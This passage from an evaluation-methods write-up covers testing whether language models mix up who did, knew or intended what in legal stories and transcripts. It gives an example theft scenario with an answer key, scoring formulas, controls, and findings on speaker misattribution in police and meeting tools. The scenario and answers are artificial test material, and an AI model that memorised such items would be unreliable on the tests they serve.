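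| Layer | Question | Ana, both versions | Ben, first | Cole, first | Ben, second | Cole, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | What did this person do? | Took the money and wounded the customer | Drove Ana | Left the till open | Drove Ana | Left the till open |
| Knowledge | Did they know that Ana was going to steal? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Knowledge | Did they know about the knife? | Yes | No | No | No | No |
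| Intention | Did they mean to steal or to help with a theft? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Responsibility | Are they to blame for taking part in a theft? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal role | What is their role in the theft under English law? | Principal | Neither | Accessory | Accessory | Neither |

The question about responsibility leaves out any carelessness on Cole's part.

Each version has 18 answers, and only eight of them differ between the two. A model that answered the first version correctly and repeated those answers for the second would get 28 of the 36 right, or 78%. Its average accuracy would look fairly good even though it had missed the only difference between the stories.

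Wrong answers to the first version point to different errors:

| What the model answers | First wrong layer | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Cole drove and Ben left the till open, but everything else is right | Act | Swap of acts |
| Ben knew about the theft, and Cole believed in the debt | Knowledge | Swap of mental states |
| Ben and Cole both knew about the theft | Knowledge | Spillover and knowledge leak |
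| Ben and Cole both believed in the debt | Knowledge | Spillover of Ben's belief, or a missed sentence about Cole |
| Cole knew about the knife | Knowledge | Knowledge leak |
| Ben believed in the debt but meant to help with a theft | Intention | Faulty inference, or Cole's intention given to Ben |
| Ben knew and intended nothing wrong but is to blame for the theft | Responsibility | Harsh standard |
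| Ben is blameless but is an accessory | Legal role | Mistake about the law |

The second version helps to explain some of these answers. A model may answer that Ben knew about the theft because it assumes that drivers in robbery stories know the plan. That model would be right about Ben in the second version, whereas one that swaps the two men's mental states would be wrong about him in both. The tester can also remove Cole from the story. If the model still answers that Ben knew, it can't be attributing Cole's knowledge to him, though it could be attributing Ana's.

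### Scoring people, stories and pairs

The simplest measure is accuracy per actor, the share of actors about whom the model is right. A tester can calculate it for one layer or for all five. Let r = 1 if the model is right about an actor and 0 if it is not. With N actors in the whole test,

accuracy per actor = (1/N) · Σ r

For the all-correct rate, let cⱼ be the product of the r's for all the actors in story j, which is 1 if the model is right about everyone and otherwise 0. With M stories,

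all-correct rate = (1/M) · Σⱼ cⱼ

The two measures can differ widely, as they did for RoBERTa in the hard cases of MUD.

The pair rate is the share of swap pairs in which both versions are right. For K pairs,

pair rate = (1/K) · Σₖ cₖ₁ · cₖ₂

where cₖ₁ and cₖ₂ are the scores for the two versions of pair k. It uses the same product as the training reward for swap pairs.

A separate measure counts spillovers. A spillover is possible whenever an actor lacks an act or mental state that someone else in the story has. The rate is

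spillover rate = s / t

where t is the number of such chances and s is the number of times the model gives the act or mental state to the person who lacks it while leaving it with everyone who has it. In the first version, the two knowledge questions offer three chances: Ben could wrongly acquire knowledge of the theft, and either man could wrongly acquire knowledge of the knife. A model that made only the mistake about Cole and the knife would have a spillover rate of 1/3 on these questions.

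The tester should count swaps separately, because in a swap the model no longer attributes the act or mental state to the person it belongs to. They should also report how often the model wrongly denies that a person did, knew or intended something, because a model that said nobody knew anything would have a spillover rate of zero.

Huang and colleagues combine cases of different sizes in another way. They average the results for the defendants in each case c to get a case score, p, and then calculate

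case-level score = Σ w꜀p꜀ / Σ w꜀, with w꜀ = log₂ n

where n is the number of defendants. A case with two defendants has a weight of 1, one with four has a weight of 2, and one with sixteen has a weight of 4. They chose a logarithm because a legal expert advised them that difficulty does not rise dramatically with the number of defendants.

Suppose a model is right about both defendants in one case and about four of eight in another. The case-level score, which weights each case by log₂ of its number of defendants, is (1 · 1 + 3 · 0.5) / 4, or 62.5%. Accuracy per defendant is 60%, and the all-correct rate is 50%. The case-level score can't replace the all-correct rate because it gives partial credit for a case with mistakes. It also gives each person in a case with sixteen defendants half the weight of a person in a case with two, which is hard to justify if the purpose is to protect individuals.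 Stories with a single actor would have no weight, because log₂ 1 is 0.

### Two hundred pairs

Suppose a model takes a test of 200 swap pairs and gets both versions right in 150 pairs, only one version right in 40 and neither in 10. It has answered 340 of the 400 stories correctly, so its all-correct rate is 85%. Its pair rate is 150/200, or 75%.

The 40 mixed pairs account for the difference. The tester should check whether the model gave the same answers to both versions in each pair. If it did, its answers didn't depend on the sentences that changed, and it got one version right by chance.

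A different set of 200 pairs would give a slightly different result. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p is

1.96 · √(p(1 – p)/K)

With p = 0.75 and K = 200, the margin is about 6 percentage points either way, so a rival model with a pair rate of 78% would not be clearly better. Halving the margin would take 800 pairs. If both models took the same test, the tester should compare them pair by pair, which is usually more precise than comparing their totals.

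The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the tester made all 200 by changing the names in 20 basic plots, and the model either passed all the pairs that shared a plot or failed them all, the test would contain only 20 independent results and the margin would be about 19 points.

### Controls

Several additions help to rule out other explanations for a high or low score:

- Stories with one actor show whether the model understands the rule when there is nobody to confuse. For example, Dan takes money from a till because he honestly believes that he has a legal right to it, which means he is not guilty of theft in England. If a model convicts Dan, its conviction of Ben is weak evidence of a mix-up.
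- Shuffled names and order, and casts of only men or only women, show whether the model relies on these details instead of the facts.
- A baseline that gives every actor the same answer shows how much of a score requires no distinctions.
- Stories in which the same answer is right for everyone catch a model that has learned to separate people automatically.
- Human readers show whether the stories and answers are clear. They should be able to look back at the text, as a model can, and answer separately before anyone resolves their disagreements.
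- Fresh stories show whether a model has memorised the test. The tester can keep some pairs private and write new ones with different plots for each round. A much lower score on the new pairs would suggest that the model had seen the old ones, provided that people find both sets equally hard.

The human comparison needs the same mixture of cases as the main test. Li and colleagues gave people 150 of their judgments. On a scale from 0 to 100 that gives each category equal weight, people scored 70.1 for corrections and Qwen3-Max scored 53.8. But both scored just under 50 for detecting errors, most likely because the sample contained only faulty judgments. The measure averages the results for faulty and correct judgments, so someone who recognised nearly all the errors would still score about 50 if the sample had no correct judgments.

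### More people or more pages

Longer cases usually involve more people, so a drop in accuracy could come from the length or the number of people. Huang and colleagues found that the length of the fact descriptions grows roughly in proportion to the number of defendants. They also built a balanced test set with 200 cases for each number of defendants from 2 to 16. This set includes enough cases with many defendants, but those cases are presumably still longer than the ones with few.

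With invented stories, a tester can vary the number of actors and the length separately. Each pair of stories could have nine versions, combining 3, 6 or 12 actors with 500, 2,000 or 8,000 words. Neutral passages, such as descriptions of the street, would bring each story to its set length. When adding an actor, the tester would remove as many neutral words as the actor's part adds. A drop in accuracy from 3 actors to 12 at a fixed length would then be due to the extra actors, and a drop from 500 words to 8,000 with the same actors would be due to the length.

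The scored questions should always concern the same three people, because the all-correct rate falls automatically when there are more people to judge. The additional characters should have acts and beliefs of their own, because otherwise they give a model little to mix up.

The tester should also vary whether the sentences about Ben's and Cole's knowledge come at the beginning, middle or end of the text. Otherwise a model that reads one part of a long text poorly might seem to have trouble with a particular person.

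### Who said what in recordings and summaries

The closest existing measurements of mix-ups in realistic material come from transcripts and summaries. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested four AI systems on 27 publicly released British police body-camera recordings. The systems had to transcribe the speech and label each utterance as coming from an officer, a member of the public or someone else.

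| System | Word error rate | Utterances with the wrong speaker |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own system | 5.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 12.5% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 13.7% | 47.6% |

The best system made few mistakes with words but still got the speaker wrong more than a quarter of the time. Mustafa and Husain warn that a system making such errors could attribute another person's threats to a suspect. Some of the errors are less serious, because an utterance also counts as wrong if the system transcribed nothing at that moment. However, the score misses mix-ups between people with the same label, such as Ben and Cole, who would both be members of the public. The recordings total only 118 minutes and include many severe, widely reported incidents.

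Errors can begin before a language model receives the text. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) explains that speech recognition can join one person's short remark to another person's longer one, so that both seem to come from one speaker. When several people discuss the same topic, a model may also summarize the discussion so generally that the differences between them disappear. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research, found reports of both wrong attribution and merged beliefs in group conversations. A test should therefore include a run with a correct transcript, to separate the language model's mistakes from the speech software's.

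In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested three OpenAI models on questions about written transcripts of 20 meetings. Although the transcripts already named the speakers, 16.0% of the 1,049 failures were speaker misattributions. These errors were more common in weaker models. Overall, the models failed on 5.2%, 10.1% and 15.3% of questions, so misattributions affected very roughly 1.6% of all questions.

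That figure probably overstates the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for difficult questions. After each round, a model planned new questions based on the kinds that had caused failures. In a comparison on five transcripts, this search found failures in 7.1% of questions, compared with 2.9% when the kinds of question were chosen at random. A similar search could find hard swap pairs, but testers should report results on those pairs separately from results on a random set. A search aimed at one model's weaknesses would also make that model look worse than other models.

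Grading a summary is harder than grading a fixed answer. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had people mark errors, including confusion of the two speakers, in 192 summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. They then asked four models to find the same errors. On a scale where guessing gives 50%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73% at detecting confused speakers, GPT-5 71%, Llama-3.1-70B 70% and Qwen2.5-32B 59%. A tester who relied on one of these models alone would miss many mix-ups or flag many that weren't there, even with just two speakers.

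The grading rules also have to deal with vague summaries. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of summaries of novels, counts it as an error if a summary swaps two characters' actions, but accepts one that blurs their identities. "One of the men left the till open" would pass because it makes no false attribution, but it doesn't show that the model knows which man it was. A follow-up question that requires a name would show whether it does.

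*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype that uses a list of individual facts to help lawyers check summaries by hand. Such a list can catch mixed-up actors only if every fact names the person who acted. If Cole left the till open but a summary blames Ben, the summary would still match "The till was open" but would not match "Cole left the till open."

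### Police reports

Police forces have reasons to run such tests before they adopt language models. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) list 15 police tasks that the models could take on in England and Wales, including turning an interview into a witness statement and finding passages in different statements that support each other. If a model attributed part of Cole's account to a customer, the customer would appear to support Cole's account when the evidence came only from Cole.

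Evaluations so far have rarely checked whether a tool mixes up who said or did what. Calder and colleagues describe a study of a tool that drafted witness statements for Hertfordshire police. The study relied on interviews with users and compared statements written by people with statements written by the tool, but the two sets came from different source material. That comparison can show which set reads better, but finding out whether the tool gave somebody's words to the wrong person requires checking each statement against its own recording. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that the Hertfordshire force trialled and then stopped using an AI transcription tool that also drafted reports.

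In the United States, some police departments use Draft One, a product from the Taser manufacturer Axon that writes reports from body-camera audio. Futurism's *Web of Crime* covers a department where a report presented dialogue from a film as something an officer had done. Officers are supposed to correct the drafts, but EFF, a digital rights group, found that no record shows whether the officer or the AI introduced a mistake in the final report. Researchers therefore can't count the tool's misattributions from finished reports alone. They would also need the first draft, the officer's changes and the recording.

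### Testing on real case files

In a real case, Ana may say that Ben knew about the theft while Ben denies it. The tester then has to replace "Did Ben know?" with questions about who says he knew, who denies it, and what the court found, if anything. If a model attributes Ana's accusation to Cole, or turns it into an accusation against Cole, it has mixed up the actors. Presenting the accusation as fact is a different error, which Ramnath and colleagues call viewpoint distortion and found in 20.8% of their summaries. This error can harm Ben as much as a mix-up.

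The grading has to make the same distinction. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) shows how a judge that looks only for contradictions can penalise a model for accurately reporting someone else's false statement. It recommends labelling a model's own false claims separately from those it attributes to others. For a case file, the label should also record whether the model named the right source.

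People in a file also go by more than one name. Ben might appear as "Mr Ortiz", "the driver" and "the second defendant", and his brother might be another Mr Ortiz. The tester needs a list that links every name to one person across all the documents. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) applies this principle to meetings by requiring a system to give each speaker the same identity in every recording. To measure how much the names matter, a tester can run the file once as it stands and once with a single name for each person.

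When facts are spread over hundreds of pages, the tester should mark the passages that support each answer and run the test twice, first with only those passages and then with the whole file. A model that passes only the first run has trouble finding the evidence or ignoring the rest of the file. A model that fails both probably can't combine the facts about each person, even when given only the relevant passages.

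Some questions, such as how much Cole is to blame, have no agreed answer. For these, the tester should have several experts answer independently and publish the spread of their answers. Where the experts agree only on the order of blame, a rank correlation like the one in SAB-Bench can measure how closely the model's ranking matches theirs. The test should also allow "The evidence doesn't settle this" as an answer and include questions where it is correct.

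Swap pairs remain useful even then, because people who disagree about a verdict may agree about how a change in the facts should shift it. Suppose the tester changes one message in the file so that it shows Ben, not Cole, learning about the theft in advance. Experts may still disagree about how severely to judge Ben, but hardly anyone would blame him less than before. The model fails if it blames Ben less or changes its verdict on Ana, so the tester can score its answers without deciding how much blame Ben deserves.
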